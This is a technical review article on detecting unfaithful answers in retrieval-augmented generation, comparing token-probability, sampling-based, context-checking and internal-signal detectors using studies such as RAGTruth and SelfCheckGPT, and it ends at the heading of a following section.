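# Limits of output-level checks and external fact-checking for detecting hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation

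## What a mismatch between an answer and its context is

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents fetched for each question instead of relying only on its training. RAG is common in search engines with written answers, company help desks and medical reference tools. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the coupling of a frozen language model, one whose training is over, with outside knowledge that its operators can update. Fetched documents make errors rarer, but the model can still write statements that the documents do not support, and these read as fluently as the rest of the answer. Researchers call such statements hallucinations, a word they also use for several other faults. A detector is any procedure that scores or labels an answer, or part of one, as hallucinated or not.

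The simplest pipeline has three steps. A search component retrieves a few passages from a collection in response to the user's question. Software then places those passages in the prompt of a language model, the generator, along with the question and an instruction to rely on them. The retrieved text in the prompt is the context. Finally, the generator writes the answer. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a typical prompt, with three passages, an instruction to answer strictly from them, and a fixed reply ("Unable to answer based on given passages") for questions that the passages do not cover. Newer systems have more stages, which Tang and colleagues trace from indexing the collection to an orchestration layer that directs everything else, but these systems also end with a model writing text with other text in its prompt.

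The generator writes one token at a time. A token is a unit of text somewhere between a single character and a whole word; by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, it comes to about four characters of English. Before each token the model computes a probability for every candidate, given all the text so far, and a selection rule picks one. For a prompt $Q$ and an answer $A$ made of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the probability of the whole answer is

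$$P(A \mid Q) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(a_j \mid Q, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}).$$

The context appears in this formula only as part of $Q$. The model's parametric knowledge, which it learned in training, affects the same probabilities through the model's weights. The model uses the same calculation to produce a name copied from the passage and a name recalled from training, and no factor in the product indicates which source influenced a given token more.

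### Support by the context and truth in the world

An answer is faithful if the context supports it, even if the context is false. It is factual if it is true, whether or not the context contains it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applies this distinction to machine-written summaries of BBC news articles. The paper defines a summary as containing a hallucination if the article doesn't support some part of it, but allows paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the article. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A model's summary got much else wrong but correctly dated the election to 2016, a year the article did not mention.

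Conversely, an answer can be false because it follows its context. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where the Games took place according to that document, and the model answers Paris. That answer is true but contradicts the document, and the faithful answer, Mars, would have been false. With Goldsmith's nomination, these examples fill all four cells.

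| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| The context supports it | Goldsmith will contest the London mayoral election (from the article on his nomination) | The 2024 Olympics took place on Mars (from the document that places them there) |
| The context does not support it | The London election is in 2016 (the article gives no year) | "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" is the new mayor (the article has no such person) |

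A detector of unfaithful answers should flag the lower row and pass the upper one, including the Mars example. A detector of falsehoods should flag the right-hand column. The two detectors agree on two of the four cells, but they may agree more often in practice. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the material their summarizers added from outside the document was wrong. However, the summarizers that started from pretrained models had the largest share of true additions, so the two detectors will probably disagree more often as generators acquire more factual knowledge.

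In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue that disagreements over what counts as hallucination usually come from an unstated choice of reference. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarization might call this a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might not. Liu, Gangal and colleagues settle such cases by specifying a reference world (a document, a database or facts about the world in general), a policy for which source takes precedence in a conflict, and a function $T$ that labels each claim $c$ in the answer true, false or unknown. Under their definition, an answer contains a hallucination if $T(c)$ is false for at least one claim.

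RAG researchers mostly apply a stricter rule, in which the context is the reference and overrides everything else, and "unknown" also counts as a failure. A faithful answer therefore needs $T(c) = \text{true}$ for every claim. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, had annotators label single sentences and counted both "Contradicted" and "Not Mentioned" as unfaithful. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on a medical RAG system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, calls the same two failures contradiction and unsupported addition. It excludes omissions and refusals because leaving something out does not add invented content.

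A faithful answer can therefore still be useless, or wrong because the search step fetched the wrong page. For this reason, *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering inside companies, scores correctness separately from faithfulness. It also notes that a response may contain both the expected answer and unsupported claims.

### RAGTruth and the ultrasound answer

Niu and colleagues built RAGTruth to study hallucinations in responses to ordinary prompts, whereas earlier collections had mostly used prompts designed to make a model hallucinate. RAGTruth has 2,965 inputs: 989 everyday questions with three passages each, 1,033 records of restaurants and nightlife businesses to turn into short overviews, and 943 news articles to summarize. Six models each answered every input once, giving 17,790 responses. Two annotators read each response and marked the exact hallucinated words, with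 a third review where the two differed considerably. They marked 14,289 spans in total, with at least one in 7,664 responses (43.1%).

The results come from six 2023 models: the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. The overall figure of 43.1% does not predict the rate for current generators, and rates differed widely even among these six. GPT-4 had a marked span in 406 of its 2,965 responses, about 14%, and Mistral 7B in 1,953, about 66%. The rate also varied by task, with annotators marking spans in 68.6% of the business overviews and 29.1% of the answers to questions. For GPT-4, they marked spans in about 5% of the answers to questions.

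The overview figure also depends partly on a labeling convention. Some fields in the business records were empty, and models often treated an empty field as "no". Annotators counted this as a hallucination, and this rule alone accounts for 209 of GPT-4's 354 spans on the task. RAGTruth also counts details that are absent from the context but may well be true as hallucinations, a choice that other researchers dispute. It gives these details an extra tag, which 13.5% of the spans have.

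RAGTruth's word-level annotations are still useful, although the models are dated. According to *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on token-level detection, RAGTruth seems to be the only public RAG benchmark whose human-marked spans are fine enough to score a detector token by token. Its annotators sorted the spans into four types, based on whether the words conflict with the context or merely have no basis in it, and whether the fault is evident or subtle.

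| Type | In the context | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of about 500 injured people travelled to Kathmandu by road | A team airlifted 500 injured people to Kathmandu |
| Subtle conflict | The law denies protection to "disparaging" trademarks | The law prohibits "disqualified" trademarks |
| Evident baseless information | A couple divorced in 1968 | The couple divorced in 1968 and later reconciled |
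| Subtle baseless information | A customer praises a bar's happy hour | The happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

By the definitions, a reader can verify an evident conflict quickly and without much context, usually because a fact, name or number is wrong. A subtle conflict shifts the meaning, often by substituting a term with other implications. Evident baseless information is fabricated detail, and subtle baseless information extends the context with inferences, sentiments or common assumptions. The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. In one example, invented opening hours are labeled "subtle", while in another, an offer of delivery added to a record that mentions only takeout is labeled "evident". Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in question answering, and a large part of each category was evident.

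One of the evident conflicts shows how little an unfaithful answer need differ from its source. The question was how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to the retrieved passage, the best time for a 3D ultrasound is from week 20 to week 32, and "the best pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks". The response, from one of the six models, recommended scheduling a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy "for the best pictures". Annotators marked the range together with the phrase about pictures, explaining that the passage ties the best pictures to weeks 24 to 30.

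Every number in that answer appears in the passage, as does the phrase "the best pictures". The passage even has the word "best" right next to the range of 20 to 32 weeks. A program that looked up each number and key phrase in the context would find them all. But the answer pairs them wrongly. The passage gives 20 to 32 weeks as a good time to go and a narrower range for the best images, while the answer promises the best images across the wider range. Someone who books week 21 on this advice will be inside the recommended period but outside the range for the best pictures. A lenient reader might accept the sentence as loose paraphrase, since the narrower range falls inside the wider one. The annotators did not, and on the strict rule they were right, since nobody could infer from the passage that week 21 gives the best pictures.

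So "evident" in RAGTruth describes how easily a person can judge the claim with the passage open. It does not measure how far the answer's wording differs from the context's, which may well matter more for an automatic detector. For detection, a subtle mismatch is an unsupported or contradicted claim that reuses the context's words, names or numbers, or departs only slightly from its meaning. The ultrasound answer is one, whatever its label in the corpus. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) gives another from its re-reading of RAGTruth. An illness affected 100 people, of whom 95 were passengers and 5 were crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew".

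### What detectors read and what they compare it with

We can sort hallucination detectors well enough by what material they read and what they compare it with.

| Detector | What it reads | What it compares this with |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level method, by probability | The probabilities of the tokens in the answer | A threshold |
| Output-level method, by sampling | The text of the answer | Further answers to the same prompt |
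| Outside fact-checker | The answer, often split into atomic claims (statements with one checkable fact each) | An encyclopedia, the web or another source apart from the context |
| Context checker | The text of the answer | The context |
| Internal-signal method | Hidden states, attention or layer-by-layer predictions | Patterns learned from labelled answers, or the signals that the context itself produced |

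Hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token, and attention is the set of weights that determine how much a token draws on the tokens before it. A context checker is a second model, which typically judges whether one text entails another, meaning that a reader who accepts the first can infer the second. In dynamic retrieval, a pipeline decides during generation whether to fetch more documents, often using one of these kinds of score as the trigger.

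Faithfulness is a relation between the answer and the context, and in the right-hand column only the context checker has the context itself. The other methods may still detect unfaithfulness indirectly. Token probabilities, for instance, depend on the whole prompt, including the passages, so an unfaithful word may well get a low probability. But experiments have to show that this link holds for the mismatches in question. Comparing the answer directly with the context can also fail. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* that an answer can contain the same entities as its source but relate them wrongly, so a comparison of entities would miss the error. The ultrasound answer does much the same with dates.

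Researchers more often classify detectors by the access they need to the model. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, calls a method black-box if it uses only generated text, gray-box if it also uses probabilities, and white-box if it needs hidden states, attention or other internal quantities. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) defines the three categories the same way.

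Others do not. Huang and colleagues list token probability and entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over candidates, under "LLM internal states". *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, groups logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, with neuron activations as white-box material. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) instead puts several attention-based detectors under uncertainty, alongside token probabilities.

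How token probabilities are classified matters because so much depends on the comparison between internal signals and everything else. Readers who see a claim that internal states reveal hallucinations have to check whether the evidence came from hidden states or token probabilities. A company can give customers token probabilities without releasing hidden states, which is a good reason to count token probabilities as output-level.

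The word "intrinsic" causes a second confusion. Maynez and colleagues called a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the source, and extrinsic if it adds material that a reader cannot infer from the source. Chen and colleagues use the terms in roughly the same way, calling content intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the context and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the context. Bang and colleagues redefine extrinsic hallucinations as those inconsistent with the training data. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the overlapping schemes for classifying errors as a sign that the field is still settling its categories.

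In "intrinsic detection", the word "intrinsic" describes the detection method rather than the type of hallucination. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues, 2025) calls its method "model-intrinsic" because it uses a language model's own hidden states and needs no knowledge base or auxiliary model. The method measures the distance between the hidden states of the prompt and those of the response, and treats a larger distance as a sign of hallucination of either kind. Niu and colleagues instead apply "intrinsic" to token probability and entropy. The ultrasound answer is an intrinsic hallucination as Maynez and colleagues use the term, but a context checker might catch it without using hidden states.

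### Scoring a detector

Li and colleagues follow the usual convention of treating a hallucinated answer as the positive case, the one the detector should find. Five measures come up repeatedly.

- Precision is the share of the answers flagged by the detector that really are hallucinated.
- Recall is the share of the hallucinated answers that the detector flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$, and is low if either of them is low.
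- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound answers that the detector passes, so that a detector which flags everything scores 50%.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a hallucinated answer picked at random gets a higher score than a sound answer picked at random, with 0.5 for pure chance and 1 for perfect separation.

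The first four metrics need a threshold to turn scores into verdicts, whereas AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. Li and colleagues report AUROC, Niu and colleagues report precision, recall and F1, and the benchmarks that Huang and colleagues tabulate use various combinations of these and balanced accuracy. Figures from different papers are therefore seldom directly comparable.

Detection can also be judged at the level of the response or the span. A response-level detector decides whether an answer contains any hallucination, while a span-level detector has to find the hallucinated words. Niu and colleagues score span detection by how many characters the detector's marking shares with the annotators'. The ultrasound response also advised waiting until at least 17 weeks for a scan to learn the baby's sex, which the passage supports. A detector that flagged that line and missed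 the unsupported one about the best pictures would get full credit at the response level but none at the span level.

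## Token probability and agreement between samples

A generator computes a probability for every token it writes, and a low probability may mean that it was guessing. Detectors that use these numbers cost almost nothing to run, and some pipelines also use them to trigger dynamic retrieval. The simplest score is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. For a prompt $Q$ and an answer $A$ of $n$ tokens, it is

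$$\log P(A \mid Q) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(a_j \mid Q, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}).$$

No token can raise this sum, so long answers tend to score worse than short ones. Dividing by $n$ gives the length-normalized log-likelihood. Researchers often reverse its sign, so that a higher number means more uncertainty, or convert it into perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}(A) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\log P(A \mid Q)\right).$$

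A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 2 means it was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Both scores judge a single answer. Predictive entropy instead measures how thinly the model spreads its probability over possible answers. In practice, software samples $B$ answers to the same prompt and averages their negative log-likelihoods:

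$$\mathrm{PE}(Q) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \log P(A_b \mid Q).$$

This treats "Paris hosted the Games" and "the Games were in Paris" as different answers. Semantic entropy corrects for that by grouping the samples by meaning. A classifier puts two samples in the same group if each entails the other. In the version tested by Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, each group $c_m$ gets its share of the samples' total probability, and semantic entropy is the entropy of those shares:

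$$P(c_m \mid Q) = \frac{\sum_{A_b \in c_m} P(A_b \mid Q)}{\sum_{b=1}^{B} P(A_b \mid Q)}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(Q) = -\sum_{m} P(c_m \mid Q)\log P(c_m \mid Q).$$

If every sample means the same thing, semantic entropy is zero, however much the wording varies.

### How SelfCheckGPT works

Many commercial systems return text without token probabilities. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) proposed a detector that needs only the text. They reasoned that if a model learned about a subject in training, it will give similar facts in each sample, while invented facts will differ between samples.

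1. The model writes the answer to be checked, with random sampling switched off.
2. It writes 20 more answers to the same prompt, with random sampling on.
3. Software compares each sentence of the main answer with each of the 20 samples.
4. It averages the 20 results into a score for the sentence, where a higher score means less agreement.

Manakul and colleagues tried five ways to make the comparison. They measured the similarity of sentences, wrote multiple-choice questions about the main answer and answered them from the samples, counted words with a simple statistical model, used a classifier to look for contradictions, and asked a language model whether each sample supported the sentence. In the last method, "yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, so a sentence that 15 of the 20 samples fail to support scores 0.75. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies the same idea to single facts instead of sentences.

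The test material was 238 Wikipedia-style articles written by GPT-3. Annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly inaccurate. The detector worked well on these articles, and so did GPT-3's own token probabilities. For finding inaccurate sentences, the probabilities had an area under the precision-recall curve of 83.2, against 73.0 for random guessing. But the experiment used no retrieved context, and the labels recorded whether sentences were true.

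In RAG, all 20 extra answers come from a prompt containing the same passages. If the model misreads a passage the same way every time, the samples will agree and the misreading will get a reassuring score.

### Are errors uncertain?

Inferring hallucination from token probabilities requires assuming that models are uncertain when they make errors, that the probabilities reflect this uncertainty, and that it remains detectable after they are averaged into one score. All three assumptions are partly true, which is why these detectors work in some tests and fail in others.

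There is a good theoretical case that errors come from uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting ignorance, much as exams do for students. A model trained this way will often guess when unsure, though this doesn't show that every error is a guess.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors. They began with trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly, to rule out ignorance. They then asked the same questions in slightly different settings, such as a request from a child who needs help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose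 the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still on the confident side of that threshold. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant, increased confidence in wrong answers. About 20% of the errors from the base version of Mistral had a probability of at least 0.5, while about the same share from the instruction-tuned version had a probability of at least 0.9. The confident errors from two different settings also overlapped more than chance would predict. For Mistral on one dataset, Simhi and colleagues found an overlap of 28%, against 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. *HACK* (2025) found a similar range, 9% to 43%, for the share of wrong answers that were confident across its own models, prompts and measures of certainty.

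These questions came without documents, so the percentages don't carry over to RAG. The models were also uncertain in 60% to 90% of the errors in Simhi and colleagues' tests, and a detector could find those errors. But the results refute the general claim that a model that has the right information will be unsure when it gets the answer wrong.

### Uncertainty about facts and about wording

Manakul and colleagues illustrate the link between probability and knowledge with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model should give most of its probability to "footballer". "John Smith is a" doesn't identify a particular person, so the model will spread its probability over many professions. In short completions like these, the uncertain token is also the one that states the fact.

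A model has more to be uncertain about in a longer sentence, including the wording. It may assign a high probability to 1914 as the year a war began and still divide its probability between "began", "started" and "broke out". Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write long answers to 200 prompts, split the answers into atomic claims, and used web searches to label the claims. They then took 223 true claims and 223 false ones.

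Qin and colleagues averaged the token probabilities over all the tokens, over the one, three or five least probable, and over the least probable 5%, 10% or 15%. They also tried the same measures with entropy. None reliably beat chance, even when restricted to tokens that name entities, which should have removed much of the noise from wording. They conclude that the probabilities reflect the model's confidence in a claim as a string of words, which changes with the phrasing, and not its confidence that the claim is correct.

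On a larger set of claims from the same model, SelfCheckGPT reached a balanced accuracy of 69.1%, so agreement between samples gave some indication of whether a claim was true. The model again wrote these long answers without retrieved documents, but the objection about wording also applies to RAG, because a model can still phrase retrieved content in different ways.

### What averaging hides

Averaging can hide an error even when the wrong token does have a low probability. In an invented example, a model writes a 12-token sentence with a wrong date. It gives the date a probability of 0.30 and each of the other eleven tokens 0.95. The mean negative log-probability is

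$$\frac{11 \times 0.0513 + 1.2040}{12} \approx 0.147.$$

Now suppose that the model also writes a correct 12-token paraphrase in less predictable words, giving each token a probability of 0.80. Its mean is $-\ln 0.80 \approx 0.223$, which is higher than the wrong sentence's mean, so the wrong sentence looks safer. The totals give the same ranking, 1.77 for the wrong sentence and 2.68 for the correct one, because the sentences are equally long. The wrong sentence would have the higher mean only if the probability of the date fell below about 0.12.

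A detector that looked only at the least probable token, rather than the average, would get this pair right, but Qin and colleagues found that rule unreliable too. One likely reason is that a correct answer of 200 tokens usually contains a few improbable ones, perhaps at an unusual verb or the start of a sentence. In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) compared perplexity with other ways of combining token probabilities on short RAG answers and found no clear difference in any of their eight tests.

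The ultrasound answer is even harder to catch, since it may not contain an improbable token. It gives weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures, but the passage gives weeks 24 to 30. The model could copy the wider range from the passage, which introduces it with "To get good pictures". The answer is wrong only because it says "for the best pictures", and the model could easily have written "best" instead of "good".

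Copying from the passage could therefore make every token of the false claim probable. Niu and colleagues did not publish token probabilities with RAGTruth, so this is a prediction based on how generators work. Comparing several sampled answers might work better than checking token probabilities. If the model wrote "24 and 30" in half of the further answers, the disagreement would expose the error, but if it usually merged the two ranges in the same way, the agreement would make the false claim look reliable.

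### What documents do to uncertainty

Adding documents to a prompt changes the probabilities of the model's possible outputs. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) examines whether uncertainty scores change in the right direction. It compares a model's answers to the same question with and without a document, and sets out five axioms for how uncertainty should change. The axioms assume that the document is trustworthy and doesn't contradict itself.

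Soudani and colleagues tested seven measures, including predictive entropy, semantic entropy and three measures of agreement between samples. They used about 3,000 questions each from NQ-open, TriviaQA and PopQA, which concentrates on obscure facts that models are less likely to know. They ran Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, sampling ten answers per question. As context, they gave the models passages retrieved by standard search methods, a hand-picked document containing the answer, or a random document from the collection.

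The table gives their averages for Llama2-chat on PopQA, before and after adding a document. The first four rows use the document that contains the answer, and the last row uses a random one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change ($p < 0.01$).

| Axiom | Answer after adding the document | What the document does | Uncertainty should | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
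| Positively consistent | Same | Supports the answer | Fall | 1.24 → 0.34* | 4.68 → 3.11* |
| Negatively consistent | Same | Contradicts the answer | Rise | 1.08 → 0.60 | 4.39 → 4.11 |
| Positively changed | Different | Contradicts the old answer and supports the new one | Fall | 1.34 → 0.27* | 4.88 → 3.05* |
| Negatively changed | Different | Supports the old answer and contradicts the new one | Rise | 1.25 → 0.46 | 4.83 → 3.69* |
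| Neutrally consistent | Same | Has no bearing on the question | Stay about the same | 0.90 → 0.91* | 3.90 → 4.32* |

(The semantic entropies are higher than the formula above would allow for ten samples, because Soudani and colleagues average the negative logarithms of the groups' probabilities without first rescaling them to add up to 1.)

Uncertainty fell sharply when the document supported the answer, as it should, but it also fell when the document contradicted the answer. Predictive entropy's 45% drop in the "negatively consistent" row was not significant, which suggests a small or very uneven group of questions. Semantic entropy provides firmer evidence. It fell significantly in both rows where it should have risen, with passages from two standard search methods, BM25 and Contriever.

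There are exceptions in the other datasets. On TriviaQA, when a document led Llama2-chat from a right answer to a wrong one, predictive entropy rose significantly, as the axiom requires. A weakness of the main test is that Soudani and colleagues counted an answer as contradicted if it didn't match the reference answer. That is reasonable when the document contains the right answer, but a passage from a search engine may contain nothing relevant to the question. They repeated the test with a classifier that compared the answer with the passage, and the results were similar.

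Their best-known finding is that irrelevant documents made the models more confident, as shown by lower predictive entropy, with no gain in accuracy. Over all the PopQA questions, Llama2-chat's average entropy fell from 1.29 without a document to 1.11 with a random one and 0.34 with the right one. Both falls were significant. Mistral's average fell from 1.51 to 0.94 with a random document.

Soudani and colleagues state this more generally than their results support. On TriviaQA, random documents significantly raised predictive entropy for both models, from 1.14 to 1.42 for Llama2-chat. On NQ-open, the fall for Llama2-chat was not significant. On PopQA, predictive entropy hardly changed when Llama2-chat kept its answer after seeing a random document, so the fall in the overall average must come from questions where it changed its answer. On those questions, an irrelevant document apparently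 led the model to a different answer, which it gave with more confidence.

*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 17B and Qwen3 80B on questions that they answered correctly both with and without a relevant document. The length-normalized log-likelihood should rise when the document is provided, and it did for all three models on TriviaQA and StrategyQA. It rose significantly only for Llama 4 on PopQA, and for none of the models on Natural Questions.

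The confidence a model states in words can also mislead, and retrieval can leave it too high or too low. *NOVA* (2026) found that even completely irrelevant passages made two 8-billion-parameter models overconfident. But *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models given one relevant passage tended to be underconfident on most types of question.

### The repair, and what it concedes

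Soudani and colleagues propose a correction that multiplies the uncertainty $U$ by a factor which depends on the document. With the weights that they found best for their strongest version, the corrected score is

$$U' = (1.20 - 0.05\,E - 0.05\,R_1 - 0.90\,R_2)\,U.$$

Here $E$ measures how well the model's answers with and without the document agree. $R_1$ measures how well the document supports the answer given without it, and $R_2$ how well it supports the answer given with it. All three range from 0 to 1. MiniCheck, a context checker, supplies $R_1$ and $R_2$. If the model keeps its answer after seeing the document, the factor is 0.20 when the document fully supports that answer and 1.15 when it doesn't support it at all, so the same raw uncertainty counts almost six times as much in the second case.

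For Llama2-chat with passages from Contriever, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.675 to 0.759 on NQ-open, from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA, and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA.

However, nearly all the weight is on $R_2$, the checker's verdict on the answer being scored. The correction therefore relies mostly on comparing the answer with the document, which provides information about support that uncertainty scores lack. The main comparison doesn't include MiniCheck on its own, so we can't tell how much the entropy still contributes. The correction also didn't fix every axiom. With semantic entropy on NQ-open, the share of cases that satisfied the "negatively consistent" axiom fell from 33.8% to 32.5%, even though the AUROC improved.

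A more basic limitation is that the study scored answers for correctness against a reference, not for faithfulness to the document. Its prompt told the model to use "either the provided document or your memorized knowledge", so a correct answer from memory counted as a success even if the document didn't support it. For this reason, a survey of uncertainty methods, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), treats correctness and grounding in the context as separate targets. An uncertainty score that predicts one poorly may predict the other better. The study also used old, small models, and its prompt limited answers to ten tokens.

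### Tests on faithfulness

Agnimo and colleagues tested how well 46 uncertainty measures predict faithfulness itself, using the RAGTruth responses of Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2. They counted a response as hallucinated if annotators had marked any span in it. RAGTruth has no token probabilities, so they fed each response back to the model that generated it and computed the probability of every token. For comparison, they ran the same measures on short factual questions without a context. The table gives the average AUROC over the three models.

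| Score | RAGTruth (is it faithful?) | Short questions (is it correct?) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| AlignScore, a model that compares two texts | 0.71 (with the context) | 0.82 (with the correct answer) |

Semantic entropy and perplexity were useful on the short questions but worse than chance on RAGTruth. Semantic entropy is a property of the prompt, so on RAGTruth it would give the same score to a faithful and an unfaithful answer to the same prompt. The responses also averaged 194 tokens, and two texts of that length seldom entail each other in full, so most samples may end up in groups of their own.

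The log-likelihood detected hallucinations better than perplexity did, but the number of tokens did better still. For Llama 2 13B, annotators found hallucinations in 27% of the shortest fifth of responses and 85% of the longest fifth. Long answers have more room for errors, and the business overviews had both the most hallucinations and the longest responses on average. The log-likelihood falls with every token, so it partly measures length, an advantage that perplexity loses by averaging over tokens.

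Length explains only part of the results, which differed by model. For Mistral, the log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.76 overall and between 0.64 and 0.75 among responses of similar length. For both Llama models, the AUROC fell to around chance or below once length was held roughly constant. An operator would have to test the score on their own generator before relying on it.

The best results for token probability come from Ansari and Agrahari. They used four somewhat newer models, from Phi-3-mini to Qwen2.5-14B, and short answers to questions from HotpotQA and SQuAD. To produce unfaithful answers, they told a model to make one unsupported change: a different name, date or number, a false connection between two retrieved facts, or a plausible extra detail. They matched faithful and unfaithful answers by length. Perplexity separated the two with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 in all eight combinations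 of model and dataset, and in each it beat all three other detectors, including an entailment classifier and a context checker trained for RAG.

These are subtle mismatches, and a false connection between retrieved facts is what went wrong in the ultrasound answer. But the way the errors were made favors perplexity as a detector. The model wrote each error because it was instructed to, and Ansari and Agrahari then scored the answer under the ordinary prompt, without that instruction. Text that a model produces only when instructed is likely to look improbable without the instruction, whereas a natural hallucination is text that the model generated under the ordinary prompt.

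Their tests on natural errors gave different results. When they gave the models only the top-ranked passage, the AUROC of perplexity fell to 0.285 for Gemma-3-4B on HotpotQA and 0.200 for Qwen2.5-14B on SQuAD, which means unsupported answers tended to have lower perplexity than supported ones. In some unsupported answers, the model supplied the decisive fact from parametric knowledge because the passage lacked it. In others, it declined to answer but repeated unsupported names from the question. Adding a second passage raised both figures to about 0.75. Each test used only 100 answers, and just seven were supported in the Qwen case, so the exact figures are uncertain.

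On 875 human-labelled answers to questions in RAGTruth, perplexity's average score for detecting hallucinations was 0.584. The four models computed perplexity on text that other models had written, which may have weakened the signal, but the gap between 0.584 and the results on planted errors is still large.

None of these tests used a leading model of 2026. Agnimo and colleagues explain that relying on human labels limited them to the responses in RAGTruth, and only open models provide the probabilities needed to score those responses. Newer generators' probabilities could be more or less informative, and the results for instruction-tuned Mistral are a reason not to assume they are more informative.

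### Key tokens and comparisons with the context removed

Averaging may be too crude a way to use token probabilities. Claim-conditioned probability instead takes the ten most likely tokens at each position and uses an entailment classifier to sort them into those that keep the meaning and those that contradict it. A split in probability between "began" and "started" then no longer counts as uncertainty, while a split between "20" and "24" does. This measure would catch the ultrasound error if the model had given "24" a substantial probability before writing "20". In Agnimo and colleagues' tests on RAGTruth, it had an AUROC of 0.76 for Mistral, the same as the plain log-likelihood, and averaged 0.61 across the three models.

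A more promising reply is to compute the probabilities twice, with the passages in the prompt and without them. If $Q_0$ is the prompt with the passages removed, the average gain per token is

$$G(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\log P(a_j \mid Q, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}) - \log P(a_j \mid Q_0, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})\Big].$$

A gain near zero means the model would have written much the same thing without the passages. Unlike the earlier scores, this one includes the context directly in the calculation. It should work well for detecting details the model adds from memory. The summarizer that dated the London election to 2016, a year missing from its article, might have given that year almost the same probability with the article removed.

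Results so far are disappointing. Agnimo and colleagues tested a version that removes the whole prompt, including the question. Its average AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.33, because hallucinated responses depended on the prompt more than sound ones did. Soudani and colleagues tried a version that compares the full probability distributions at each token, using it in place of MiniCheck in their correction. On NQ-open, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell slightly, from 0.675 to 0.671.

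One problem is that the calculations with and without the passage both include the answer so far. Once the model has copied a fact from the passage, that fact helps to predict later tokens even when the passage is removed, so those tokens seem not to depend on the passage. *CORTEX* addresses this by tracing the passage's influence through the earlier tokens, but it uses the model's internal representations to do so. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) also measures how far the context shifts the model's predictions, and combines this with how predictions change from layer to layer, so it too relies partly on the model's internals. It reports an AUROC up to 13% higher than earlier methods of this kind on one RAG benchmark.

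The other difficulty would remain even with perfect measurements. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* divides grounding into contextual support (whether the context backs the answer) and causal reliance (whether the model used the context to produce it). Comparing probabilities with and without the passages measures reliance. In the ultrasound answer, the model very probably took "20 and 32 weeks" from the passage. If, for illustration, "32" had a probability of 0.90 with the passage and 0.01 without it, the gain for that token would be 4.5. That would be a strong sign of reliance, but the claim would still be wrong.

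## Retrieving more text during generation

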